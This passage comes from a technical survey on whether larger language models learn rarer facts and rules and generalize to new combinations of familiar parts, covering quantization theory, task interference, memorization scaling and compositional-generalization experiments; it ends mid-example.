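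A model can learn to use facts without storing many of them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text, which gave them little chance to memorize facts about particular people and places. Without a supporting passage, one such model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for the same design trained on ordinary text. When the models answered from a supplied passage, confidence matched accuracy more closely in those trained on anonymized text, with an average gap of 9 points, compared with 13 for the ordinary models.

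Retrieval removes much of the reason to build a larger model to handle rare facts, provided that someone has written the fact down and the system can find it with a search. The search can be hard when the model hasn't learned the relevant concept. For example, a model that hasn't learned about a disease can't search for it by name, so it has to search by symptoms that many diseases share. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, cites a test in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the patients' relevant features.

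### Why facts are a poor test of rules

No rule gives the year a particular museum opened. Li estimates that storing a founding year takes about 9 bits, even if the model has already learned that the year must fall between 1500 and 2025. According to *Physics of Language Models*, a study based on controlled datasets, language models store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Each founding year therefore uses the capacity of four or five parameters, whereas a rule such as column addition takes up space only once.

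Everyone in the debate should expect larger models to recall rare facts better. Chollet thinks a model is a database of text and small programs, and a larger database would have room for more entries. Gwern thinks a model learns rules, but it would still need room to store whatever the rules can't produce. The results count only against the claim that size helps just with common material.

Progress over time also suggests that size affects the two kinds of knowledge differently. In Li's comparison, recall of obscure facts stayed flat among models of the same size, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently found ways to improve reasoning without adding parameters, although some of the gain may come from training on similar questions.

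Extra capacity to store facts might make a model less likely to learn rules, which would count against Gwern's argument. Badhe and colleagues report work by Barron and White in which models with little capacity tended to learn rules, while larger ones stored individual facts and became worse at extending the rules to new cases.

A model can also be too small to learn a rule that is rare in its training text. Gu and colleagues repeated their experiment with worked examples of finding the slope of a line between two points. The coordinates ran from 0 to 99, which allows nearly 100 million different questions, far more than models of this size could store one by one. Again, models below a certain size failed at the task, while larger ones trained on the same mixture of text learned it.

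## Why larger models learn patterns that smaller ones miss

In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, a model had to reach a certain size before it learned a fact or rule that was rare in its training text. Several theories explain why, and most start from the observation that a few patterns in language are useful all the time, while a great many others are useful only occasionally. A larger model learns more of the occasionally useful ones. The theories disagree about what the patterns are and what stops a small model from learning the rarer ones.

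### Skills in order of frequency

The best-known theory, proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is that knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta. A unit might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it.

Suppose we rank the units by how often they help to predict a token, with k = 1 for the most useful. The theory assumes that these frequencies follow a power law:

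p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose also that each prediction depends on a single unit, with a loss of b if the model lacks the unit and a lower loss, a, if it has it. Training favours whatever lowers the average loss most, so a model that has learned n units should have the n most common ones. Its average loss is then

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

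The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that depend on units the model has not learned. It is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) beyond n, which is n^−α/α, so

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to N, and the loss above a falls as N^−α, the same form as the size term in Hoffmann's formula. The table uses Hoffmann's exponent, α = 0.34.

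| Units learned | Uses of the most common unit for each use of the rarest one learned | Remaining loss above a, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,500 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 229,000 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 5 million | 21% |

Each tenfold increase in units lets the model learn patterns about 22 times rarer (10^1.34). From the first row to the second, the model learns 9,000 more patterns, but the remaining loss only roughly halves because those patterns rarely occur.

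A model also needs enough examples of each unit. If it needs τ examples, the rarest unit it can learn from D tokens is the one for which D × p_n = τ. With ten times as much text, a model can therefore learn patterns ten times rarer, which means 5.6 times as many units when α = 0.34. If τ were 1,000, no model could learn a pattern that occurs less than once in 1.4 billion tokens from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training on the same text several times. Repeated passes add no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

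### Testing the theory

Michaud and colleagues first checked that the mechanism works when the data consist of separate skills. They built a task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. Small networks with 10 to 500 hidden units learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. Each subtask had an approximate network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded, but the average loss still fell smoothly as the networks grew.

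The evidence from language models is weaker. The team measured the loss of the open Pythia models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters excluding embeddings, on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped sharply at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. This fits the theory if most predictions draw on several units, but Michaud and colleagues admit that a smooth underlying process might explain it more simply. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops may be due to chance. The study of individual tokens by Wang and colleagues, which used far more training runs, is better evidence that models improve in steps.

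To look for the units, the team compared gradients. If a model makes two predictions with the same internal machinery, training on either should adjust the same parameters. They sorted 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently into 400 clusters, many of which had a recognizable pattern, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory also predicts how quickly cluster size should fall with rank. Based on the Pythia models' scaling exponent of 0.083, the slope should have been −1.08, and the team measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory. On the odd-or-even task, where they knew the slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

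The theory also predicts that if loss falls with model size as N^−α, it should fall with data as D^(−α/(α+1)), so a size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25. Hoffmann's published figure was 0.28, which Michaud's team counted as mild support. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues removes that support, since it gives 0.37 where the theory implies 0.26. This mismatch doesn't rule out discrete units. Even in the odd-or-even task, where the units were discrete by design, loss fell over training with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because networks learned the rare subtasks sooner than expected. The figure of 22 is similarly uncertain, since it would be 12 with the Pythia exponent. The theory also doesn't match the measurements of recalled references by Smith and colleagues, who found that a topic ten times rarer took only about twice the parameters, where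 α = 0.34 implies 5.6 times.

Another weakness of the theory, raised in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), is that it treats skills as independent. A model can hardly learn long division before subtraction, however often each appears in the training data. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks composed of them. How soon a model learns a skill would then depend on what else it has learned as well as on how often the skill appears. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the theory to model design, arguing that an architecture able to express more kinds of computation gains more from scaling.

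### Why common tasks crowd out rare ones

Michaud's theory assumes that a small model runs out of capacity. Huang and colleagues explain how common tasks use up that capacity during training, and why more data may not help.

Huang and colleagues begin with the scaling law. Hoffmann's published constants give a loss of 1.927 for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters could match that with enough extra text, since its loss would approach 1.852 as the data grew without limit, but the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters would never fall below 2.044. If the formula holds that far, the text must contain something that the largest of these models learns and the smallest never would. Huang and colleagues use this argument only to motivate their experiments, since nobody knows whether the power law continues indefinitely.

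To find out what the small model misses, they studied a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks. Each task depends on several features of the input, some more strongly than others. The network must compress its input into N numbers, where N is its width, and make all its predictions from them. They proved that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest frequency times strength, where a feature's frequency is the share of examples that come from its task. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

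| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, strongest feature | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, strongest feature | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task, although it could represent the task and would need only one unit for the task's strongest feature. A network of width 5 learns that feature. The smaller network misses it because, with this mixture of data, refining its answers on the common task reduces the loss more. In experiments with 32 tasks, the losses closely matched this rule, and training ten times longer did not help.

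The ranking describes where training ends up. During training, a batch with rare examples moves a small network towards the rare feature, at the expense of a weak feature of the common task. Later batches of common examples move it back, because the common feature is worth more on average (0.059 against 0.050 in the table). The network therefore repeatedly learns a little about the rare task and forgets it.

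A wide network avoids this because it can learn the common tasks almost completely. Training adjusts parameters only to the extent that errors remain, so common examples then hardly change the network. It therefore keeps what it learned from one batch of rare examples until the next arrives.

Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplying all the missing examples at once to keep the total number of examples the same. Small networks learned some of the task after each burst but lost nearly all of it before the next, while large networks kept most of what they had learned and built on it.

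### Adding rare rules to a language model's training data

The team then trained five language models from scratch, with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They mixed in two tasks that ordinary text was very unlikely to contain. Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99.

In the comparison task, a label follows each pair of these tokens, showing whether the first has the lower value. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" stands for "true", so "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the modular-addition task, the pair is followed by the token whose value is the sum of the two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

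Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The team trained models on half of them and kept the other half for testing. They also varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch of text to one in every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a model would see only about 5,000 examples in a 50,000-batch run.

Larger models learned the tasks even when they appeared too rarely in training for smaller models to learn them. Their accuracy also rose on pairs held out of training. A model that had only memorized its examples would have had to guess on these pairs, and the words' meanings would not have helped, because the hidden values were random. The larger models must therefore have inferred something about the values from the pairs they had seen. Modular addition was harder, and only larger models that saw the task relatively often showed "grokking", in which a network first memorizes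 its examples and much later starts to get new ones right.

Traces of these rules appeared inside the models. For the comparison task, the 100 tokens lay in order of their hidden values along a single direction in the first layer. For modular addition, the models represented the values as waves, which suit numbers that wrap around at 100. These patterns were clearer in larger models and closely tracked accuracy on the held-out pairs.

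The experiment is strong evidence that size helps a model learn a rare rule, but the rule was rare only as a share of the text. The training pairs covered half of all possible pairs, so each token appeared in about 100 of them. Chollet could reasonably describe the result as filling in a half-completed table. The model had a chance to learn the value of every token in the test pairs, and every test question used the same rule as the training pairs.

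The language models also showed signs of the interference found in the simple network. They learned less from the same number of comparison examples when the examples came in widely spaced bursts. The team also measured how much the parameter adjustments from ordinary text overlapped with the direction needed for the comparison task, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The overlap averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, where it varied widely from batch to batch, and less than 0.0001 in the model with 1 billion.

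Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters, or models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that such models learn from ordinary text, so the results might differ for much rarer tasks. In the language models, they varied how often the tasks appeared but not how complex they were. They regard interference as one cause among several, since larger models can also represent more functions and may learn more from each example. They add that including more examples of a task may be cheaper than building a larger model, and that a small model can often learn what it missed with further training.

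In their account, memorization also helps models learn rules, because a model has to retain scattered examples long enough to find what they have in common. This may still be compatible with Barron and White's finding that larger models became worse at extending rules, if extra capacity helps only until a model can store every example it sees and no longer needs a rule to fit them.

### Memorizing random sequences

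Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) studied memorization on its own in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits, with the k-th most common sequence appearing with frequency proportional to 1/k. Random digits follow no rule, so a model could predict them only by storing them. Storage capacity grew in proportion to model size, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

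Models also memorized faster as training went on. Rarer sequences took longer to appear often enough to be memorized, but by then fewer appearances were needed. In the 12-layer models, the number needed fell as k^−0.7, so a sequence ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many appearances. The exponent was the same for models of every size, but larger models followed the curve further, to sequences that smaller ones never memorized.

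This result suggests that Michaud's theory oversimplifies by treating τ, the number of examples a model needs, as fixed. It also suggests how a large model might learn a fact it sees only once or twice, a case the experiments with invented biographies did not test. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones partway through training, models memorized the new set faster than they had memorized the old one. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, stored some new sequences after seeing them once.

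Immediately after the change, though, accuracy fell to chance. The models had learned a better way to store sequences, but this gave them no information about what the new ones contained. They also forgot the old sequences as they learned the new ones. Unlike this test, real text contains both arbitrary facts and reusable rules, and the team did not study how the two compete for capacity.

### Scaling laws without separate skills

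A power law in the loss does not show that a model is learning separate skills, because other mechanisms produce the same kind of curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) summarizes a purely geometric theory that Sharma and Kaplan developed. In this theory, the data lie on a surface with D dimensions, and the network approximates the right answers separately on each small patch of it. More parameters allow smaller patches, so the error falls as N^(−c/D), where N is the number of parameters and c is at least 4 for ReLU networks. Taken literally with c = 4, the theory would imply that Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 corresponds to a surface with about 12 dimensions.

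Of the mathematical theories, the geometric theory is the closest to the view that larger models only interpolate better. In this theory, extra parameters let a model fit more closely where there are data. The theory makes no prediction about cases away from the surface on which the data lie.

Brill's own theory combines geometry with the idea of separate skills. He treats the data as a set of points and links neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. If the links form many separate clusters, a model learns them roughly one at a time, as in Michaud's theory. If one giant cluster dominates, the geometric theory applies. He defines a point with no links as "out of distribution" and assumes that a model of any size can only memorize it, not generalize to it.

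The predicted exponent is hard to compare with real models because it depends on how degrees of freedom are counted. It is 1 if every parameter counts as an independent degree of freedom and about 0.39 under another plausible way of counting. Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters with a method that predicts from the nearest known point, not with a language model.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives scaling laws from measurable properties of text. In its account, more training data helps because it lets a model use words further back. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). The random noise in estimating that link from P tokens of text shrinks as P^(−1/2). The link becomes detectable when it is about as large as the noise, so the usable distance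 grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−γ) when the model can use n earlier tokens, the loss above its floor should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

β and γ can both be estimated without using the scaling curve. They predict an exponent of 0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the curves of models trained on these texts were consistent with both predictions. Michaud's theory has had no comparable success on natural language. However, the theory that uses β and γ concerns the amount of data, not the number of parameters, and its tests covered links across only a few tens of tokens. For unfamiliar cases, it implies that a model normally cannot use a relationship until the training text contains enough evidence to distinguish it from noise.

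*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) questions whether the frequencies of skills determine the scaling exponent at all. The study used text generated by an artificial grammar that expands symbols into smaller ones over several levels. For next-token prediction, the exponent depended on this hierarchy and did not change when some of the grammar's rules were made much rarer than others. Rare rules still took more data to learn, and a model could not deduce them from common ones because the rules were, by design, random and unrelated. In a real language, a rare construction often resembles a common one, so results from this grammar probably understate how much a model can carry over from common constructions to rare ones.

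*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) uses a simple mathematical model to predict where scaling stops helping. It treats data as a mixture of independent patterns whose strengths follow a power law. In this model, loss keeps falling as the model and the data grow together, but the power law breaks down once they exceed the number of patterns in the source, since a larger model then has no more patterns of this kind to learn.

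The other model predicts each word from the one before it. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) limits the model's width and shows that extra text cannot remove the resulting error. This supports the claim by Huang's team that data cannot always make up for size, and it doesn't rely on the assumption of separate skills. The paper's formula closely matched curves from two collections of real text. However, the model's word representations are random and fixed, while a language model learns its own.

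### Patterns that never appear

These theories explain how larger models learn rarer patterns in their training data, but they give no reason to expect a model to learn a rule that never appears there. In Michaud's theory, such a rule has a frequency of zero, so the number of examples never reaches the threshold. In Huang's theory, the feature's frequency times its strength is also zero, however strong it is, so making the model wider doesn't raise its rank. Marcus's copying networks, whose training strings never ended in 1, are a simple example.

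However, a new problem doesn't always require a new rule. The models never saw the held-out pairs of the comparison task in training, but they learned the order of the tokens from other pairs. Similarly, if a model has learned one general skill for shifting letters, what matters is how often that skill is used in the training data, which may be often even when a particular shift is absent.

Neither Michaud's theory nor Huang's predicts whether a model that has learned two skills perfectly can use the output of one as the input to the other if the skills never appeared together in training. Michaud's derivation assumes that each prediction depends on one skill, and Huang's simple network learns tasks that share no features.

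## New combinations of familiar parts

A model that has learned two skills separately may still fail when a problem needs both at once. Chollet's view implies that larger models will keep failing on combinations they have not seen, while Gwern's implies that they will fail less and less. Controlled experiments support each view under different conditions. Larger networks can become much better at new combinations if each part appears in enough different combinations in the training data, but some gaps in that data cause networks of every size to fail.

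### A worked example

COGS is a set of English sentences paired with logical formulas that record who did what to whom. A model trains on some of these pairs and then has to write the formulas for new sentences. In one test, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test sentences. The two longer sentences below come from *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026).

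| | As the object | As the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noun phrase | In training: "Noah ate the cake" | In training: "The pizza burned" |
| Noun phrase with "on", "in" or "beside" | In training: "Noah ate the cake on the plate" | Only in the test: "The pizza in the oven burned" |

To succeed, a model has to treat short and long noun phrases as the same kind of thing and apply what it learned about plain subjects to longer ones. The training sentences fit the rule that any noun phrase can be a subject, but they also fit the rule that only plain noun phrases can. As with Ord's two functions, more sentences of the same kind cannot show which rule is right. Small transformers trained on the original COGS sentences get none of the long subjects right.

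COGS also has tests of this kind for single words. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Small transformers do far better on these tests, often with close to 100% accuracy, so several researchers concluded that new forms are harder for transformers than new words.

### Three ways to use a larger model

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) were the first to study systematically how model size affects performance on such tests, in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. They used Google's T5 models, which have 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and its PaLM models, which have 8, 62 or 540 billion. The tests came from COGS and three other collections in which a model turns a sentence into a formula, a database query or a command.

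The team adapted the models to these tasks in three ways. Fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters on the training examples. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and learns a short sequence of artificial tokens to put in front of each question. The third method involves no training of the model, and a search program puts similar solved examples into the prompt. The table gives accuracy on new combinations for the smallest and largest models.

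| Test | T5 fine-tuned, 60 million → 11 billion | T5 prompt-tuned, 60 million → 11 billion | PaLM with examples in the prompt, 8 billion → 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 89% → 90% | 66% → 90% | 32% → 59% |
| CFQ, database queries (average of three splits) | 28% → 37% | 0% → 38% | 1% → 8% |
| GeoQuery, geography questions (average of three splits) | 68% → 68% | 55% → 81% | 43% → 64% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, calendar requests | 59% → 59% | 0% → 24% | 3% → 12% |

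Fine-tuned models hardly improved with size, except on CFQ, where PaLM rose from 34% at 8 billion parameters to 53% at 62 billion. With examples in the prompt, accuracy rose steadily with size, but the 540-billion-parameter model still scored below the smallest fine-tuned one in every row. Prompt tuning gained most from size. The models whose accuracy stayed flat still had room to improve, since faulty data explained only about 15% of the errors on GeoQuery's new combinations and 10% of those on the calendar requests.

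Larger fine-tuned models made fewer syntax errors but were more likely to fall back on familiar patterns. When asked to schedule a Tuesday meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the team's members and invited them. The largest instead created an event titled "Team Meeting". On one GeoQuery split, 72% of the largest T5's errors replaced the correct three-symbol sequence with one more common in the training data. The failure to combine skills did not appear to grow with size under the other two methods, so fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may have suppressed abilities that the larger models had.

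Accuracy on the calendar requests depended far more on the number of training examples than on model size. These requests combine two skills, creating events and looking people up in an organization chart, and the training data contained only 8, 16 or 32 requests that needed both. Going from 8 such requests to 32 raised the largest T5 model's accuracy from 11% to 59% and the smallest's from 16% to 59%. The largest model has 180 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its accuracy was 4 points lower with 8 requests and less than 1 point higher with 32. The team ran each test only once, so these small differences between models may be due to chance, but the gains from 24 extra examples are far too large for that.

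### Larger networks that combine modules

Much clearer evidence that size can help comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They invented a family of tasks built from M modules, where each task uses up to K of them. Given an input x, which is a list of numbers, the right answer is:

answer = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M) · x)

Each module Θ is a table of weights. The number z in front of it is 0 if the task does not use that module, and between 0.5 and 1 if it does. Ω is another table of weights, the same for every task. A task is therefore a particular mixture of modules, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as modules are added. There are 8,008 ways to choose six modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32.

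The learner was an ordinary multilayer network with no built-in knowledge of modules. It had to produce the answer from x and a description of the task. The team withheld between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks from training, then scored the network on those tasks by the share of variation in the right answers that its predictions explained, where 1 is perfect.

Scores on the withheld tasks rose as the team added training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for a score above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so larger families needed a smaller fraction of their tasks for training. With enough training tasks, wider and deeper networks consistently did better on the withheld ones. This result is the most direct evidence against the view that size only improves interpolation, because the larger networks had more room to memorize the training tasks and were trained on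 no more combinations than the smaller ones. The team found the same pattern in a second family of tasks, in which an agent in a grid world pursues mixtures of goals.

Larger networks were also better at using the task description. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks scored 1.00 when the description listed the modules or named them in a sentence. They scored between 0.95 and 0.98 when a complicated function scrambled the list or when the description contained only solved examples, but some of these descriptions required larger networks.

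Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a fairly small network can handle every task in the family. To get all the answers right to within an error of ε, it needs a number of neurons proportional to at most:

1/√ε + M

Doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32 therefore at most doubles this limit, although it multiplies the number of ways to choose six modules by 113. The theorem makes the argument from simplicity precise for one kind of problem, but it doesn't show that training will find such a network.

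Successful networks seem to represent the modules separately. The team trained a linear decoder to identify the modules in a task from the network's internal activity, and the decoder's accuracy correlated closely with the network's score on withheld tasks. Networks that failed had often lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input listed the modules. The correlation was weaker in four image generators, which the team tested with requests such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt.

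These tasks are simpler than language because all the modules in a task are added together at once, so the network never has to use one module's output as another's input. The experiments also used networks far smaller than language models, and the team controlled exactly which combinations appeared in training.

### Gaps that size cannot fill

Redhardt and colleagues found that networks failed to generalize from two kinds of training set. In one, some modules never appeared. In the other, every module appeared, but the modules were split into groups, and modules from different groups never appeared together.

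A simpler case shows why separate groups are a problem. Suppose each part has a hidden value, and the answer is the difference between the values of two parts. If A, B and C appear only with each other in training, and D, E and F only with each other, then adding 10 to the values of D, E and F leaves every training answer the same but changes the answer for every mixed pair, such as A and D. Redhardt and colleagues proved that in their tasks, too, different sets of modules can agree on every training combination but disagree on the mixed ones. A larger network can't recover information that the training data don't contain.

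Scores also fell when some modules were rarely used, but not when a few were very common. The drop therefore came from some modules appearing too rarely, rather than from unequal frequencies.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) report an experiment on images that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and tested them on pairs of properties that had not appeared together during training. Training on four times as many images of the same pairs hardly helped, and accuracy on new pairs stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones.

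However, this experiment used three values for each property and showed each value with only one partner. For example, every red object might be a square, every blue one a circle and every green one a triangle. A network could then identify each shape from its colour and make no mistakes in training. This is the most extreme form of the problem of separate groups, with three groups of one pair each, so no number of extra images could have solved it. The result shows that more data of the same kind cannot replace missing combinations. The team did not vary network size in these tests, so the result is not evidence about the effect of size.

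Training on more varied combinations did help. When training covered less than about 10% of the possible pairs, networks performed at chance on new ones. With 25% to 75% coverage, accuracy rose to 60–80%, and above 75% coverage it passed 90% on most of the image collections. These figures somewhat overstate the networks' ability, because the team picked the best version of each network by its score on the test itself.

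These networks needed three-quarters of the combinations, while Redhardt's could manage with a small fraction. Percentages are probably the wrong measure, because the number of different combinations in which a part appears seems to matter more than the share of all combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, covering 10% of the pairs matches each colour with one shape, and covering 75% matches it with seven or eight. With 32 modules taken six at a time, 1% of the combinations is still about 9,000, and each module appears in about 1,700 of them.

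Uselis and colleagues proved that a network can classify every new pair of colour and shape perfectly after seeing each colour with only two shapes and each shape with only two colours, provided it represents a pair as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. But their networks developed such representations only after seeing most of the combinations. Large pretrained image models partly had them and did better on new pairs than networks trained from scratch, but they also improved as the training pairs became more varied.

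### New words and new forms

Moisio and colleagues think varied training data also explain why new forms seemed harder for transformers than new words. They measured what they call type diversity, the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way to build a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" counts as another. If the training data include many kinds of noun phrase as both subjects and objects, they give the model more evidence that all of them are interchangeable.

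The team tested this on the long subjects in the worked example. They added new kinds of phrase to the training sentences one after another, but never included a subject like "the pizza in the oven".

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on long subjects |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Subjects such as "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
| Objects of the same kind | 16.8% |
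| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row tests whether more data alone helps. Its training set has 60% more sentences than the original, which led to a score of 2.1%, and the extra sentences of the old kinds made no difference. Adding verb tenses tests whether variety alone helps, because it makes the sentences more varied without adding new kinds of noun phrase. It raised the average by only 4 points, well within the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 10 points or more in the middle of the table.

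To compare words with forms fairly, the team needed equal diversity in both. They built 120 training sets of roughly equal length in SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "run and turn around right". The sets differed in how many verbs, verb phrases and sentence patterns they contained. Models then had to use a verb, verb phrase or sentence pattern that they had seen in only one simple example. In all three cases, accuracy rose from 0–3% when training contained few other items of the same type to 60–90% when it contained many, and words were no easier than forms. The original COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase, so the earlier comparisons had tested words that had many other items of the same type in training against forms that had few.

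Diversity does not remove every difficulty. On SLOG, a harder set of tests with many unfamiliar forms, adding new kinds of phrase and simplifying the formulas raised average accuracy from 28% to 48%, but accuracy on subjects with relative clauses stayed below 2%. The order of the parts in a formula also strongly affected results on some tests, although it did not change the meaning.

These models were small, and the team did not study the effect of size. According to work by Jabbar and colleagues that Moisio's team discusses, language models trained on ordinary text have no trouble with the COGS subjects. Ordinary text has many subjects like "the pizza in the oven", so the test only gives those models new words in a familiar form. A language has far fewer kinds of phrase than words, and most of the common kinds occur constantly. New forms should therefore be harder mainly when they belong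 to a type with few other members.

### New sequences with familiar results

A model can also solve a new combination by treating it as one it already knows. Suppose a model has learned to apply "keep only the vowels" and then "pick the most frequent letter", and is tested on the reverse order. For "banana", both orders give "a", so a model tested on words like this could succeed by repeating what it learned about the first order. For "pepper", the first order gives "e", but the reverse order gives nothing, because it picks "p" and then deletes it.

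In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six functions to strings of six letters. Some models learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write out the result of each step.

In one set of tests, each function was a random code that replaced every letter with another, so almost every sequence of functions had a different overall effect. Models that gave only the final answer scored 0% on new sequences of every length, while models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect. Another set used functions such as sorting and keeping only the vowels, where different sequences often have the same effect. On these tests, answer-only models scored 4% when no test sequence had the same effect as a training sequence, and 70% when every test sequence did.

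The main experiments used three-layer models. Models with 12 layers showed similar trends, so this modest increase in size did not make the answer-only approach work. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the outputs of short computer programs. It improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only slightly otherwise.

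Even when models wrote out the steps, accuracy fell steadily as functions in the test appeared in positions that had been less common in training. A model may sort a string correctly when sorting is the second step but make mistakes when it is the first.

### Splitting a new task into familiar steps

Developers can now have software do much of the combining. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, write that current models are still unreliable at compositional generalization, even though they can solve superhuman tasks. They study harnesses, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools. In their preferred harness, the full text of a problem stays outside the prompt, and the model writes a short program that sends small pieces of the text to fresh copies of the model and combines their answers. Each copy gets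 a familiar kind of request, even if the overall task is new.

The team trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on one task and tested it on another that required a similar strategy in a different domain. In one case, the model trained on questions about a collection of general queries and was tested on questions about spam. In another, it trained on classifying opinions on Twitter and was tested on finding errors in transcripts of conversations with language models. The model improved about as fast in training without a harness as with one, but the gains carried over poorly to the new task, whereas they carried over best with the preferred harness.

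Further training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's scores on eight difficult tasks by an average of 27% in the same harness, while the model used about half as many tokens. The number of parameters did not change, so results on new combinations can improve without a larger model. It is also harder to judge the effect of size from the performance of current systems, because part of the combining may happen in the harness.

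### Composition and analogy

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of going beyond known facts. Composition chains two relations. If Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, then Alice is Carol's grandmother. Analogy matches things that play the same role in different settings, such as the sun in the solar system and the nucleus in an atom. The team trained very small transformers on two sets of invented entities with the same pattern of relations. They held back from training a tenth of the two-step facts and a tenth of the matches between the sets.

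Composition improved steadily as the models became wider or deeper, but analogy did not. Models with a width of 64 almost never learned analogy, those with widths of 128 and 256 often did, and those with a width of 512 had more trouble again. Deeper models also did worse at first but recovered with different learning rates. The uneven results may therefore reflect training settings that did not suit every size, so they are weak evidence that analogy itself gets harder for larger models.

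The steady curve for composition is also less informative than it looks. By default, each set had 10 entities, or 90 ordered pairs, and the team drew each pair's relation at random from 10,000 labels, so nearly every pair in a set had its own label. A model could therefore usually find the final entity from the first entity's set and the second label, without working out the entity in between. Larger models may simply have learned these labels faster.

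### Whether size reduces the coverage a model needs

If larger models needed less varied training data, developers could make up for thin coverage by adding parameters. The most direct evidence on this comes from Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They give an exact definition of coverage. Suppose the training data contain these three facts:

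- A B X gives P.
- C D X gives P.
- A B Y gives Q.

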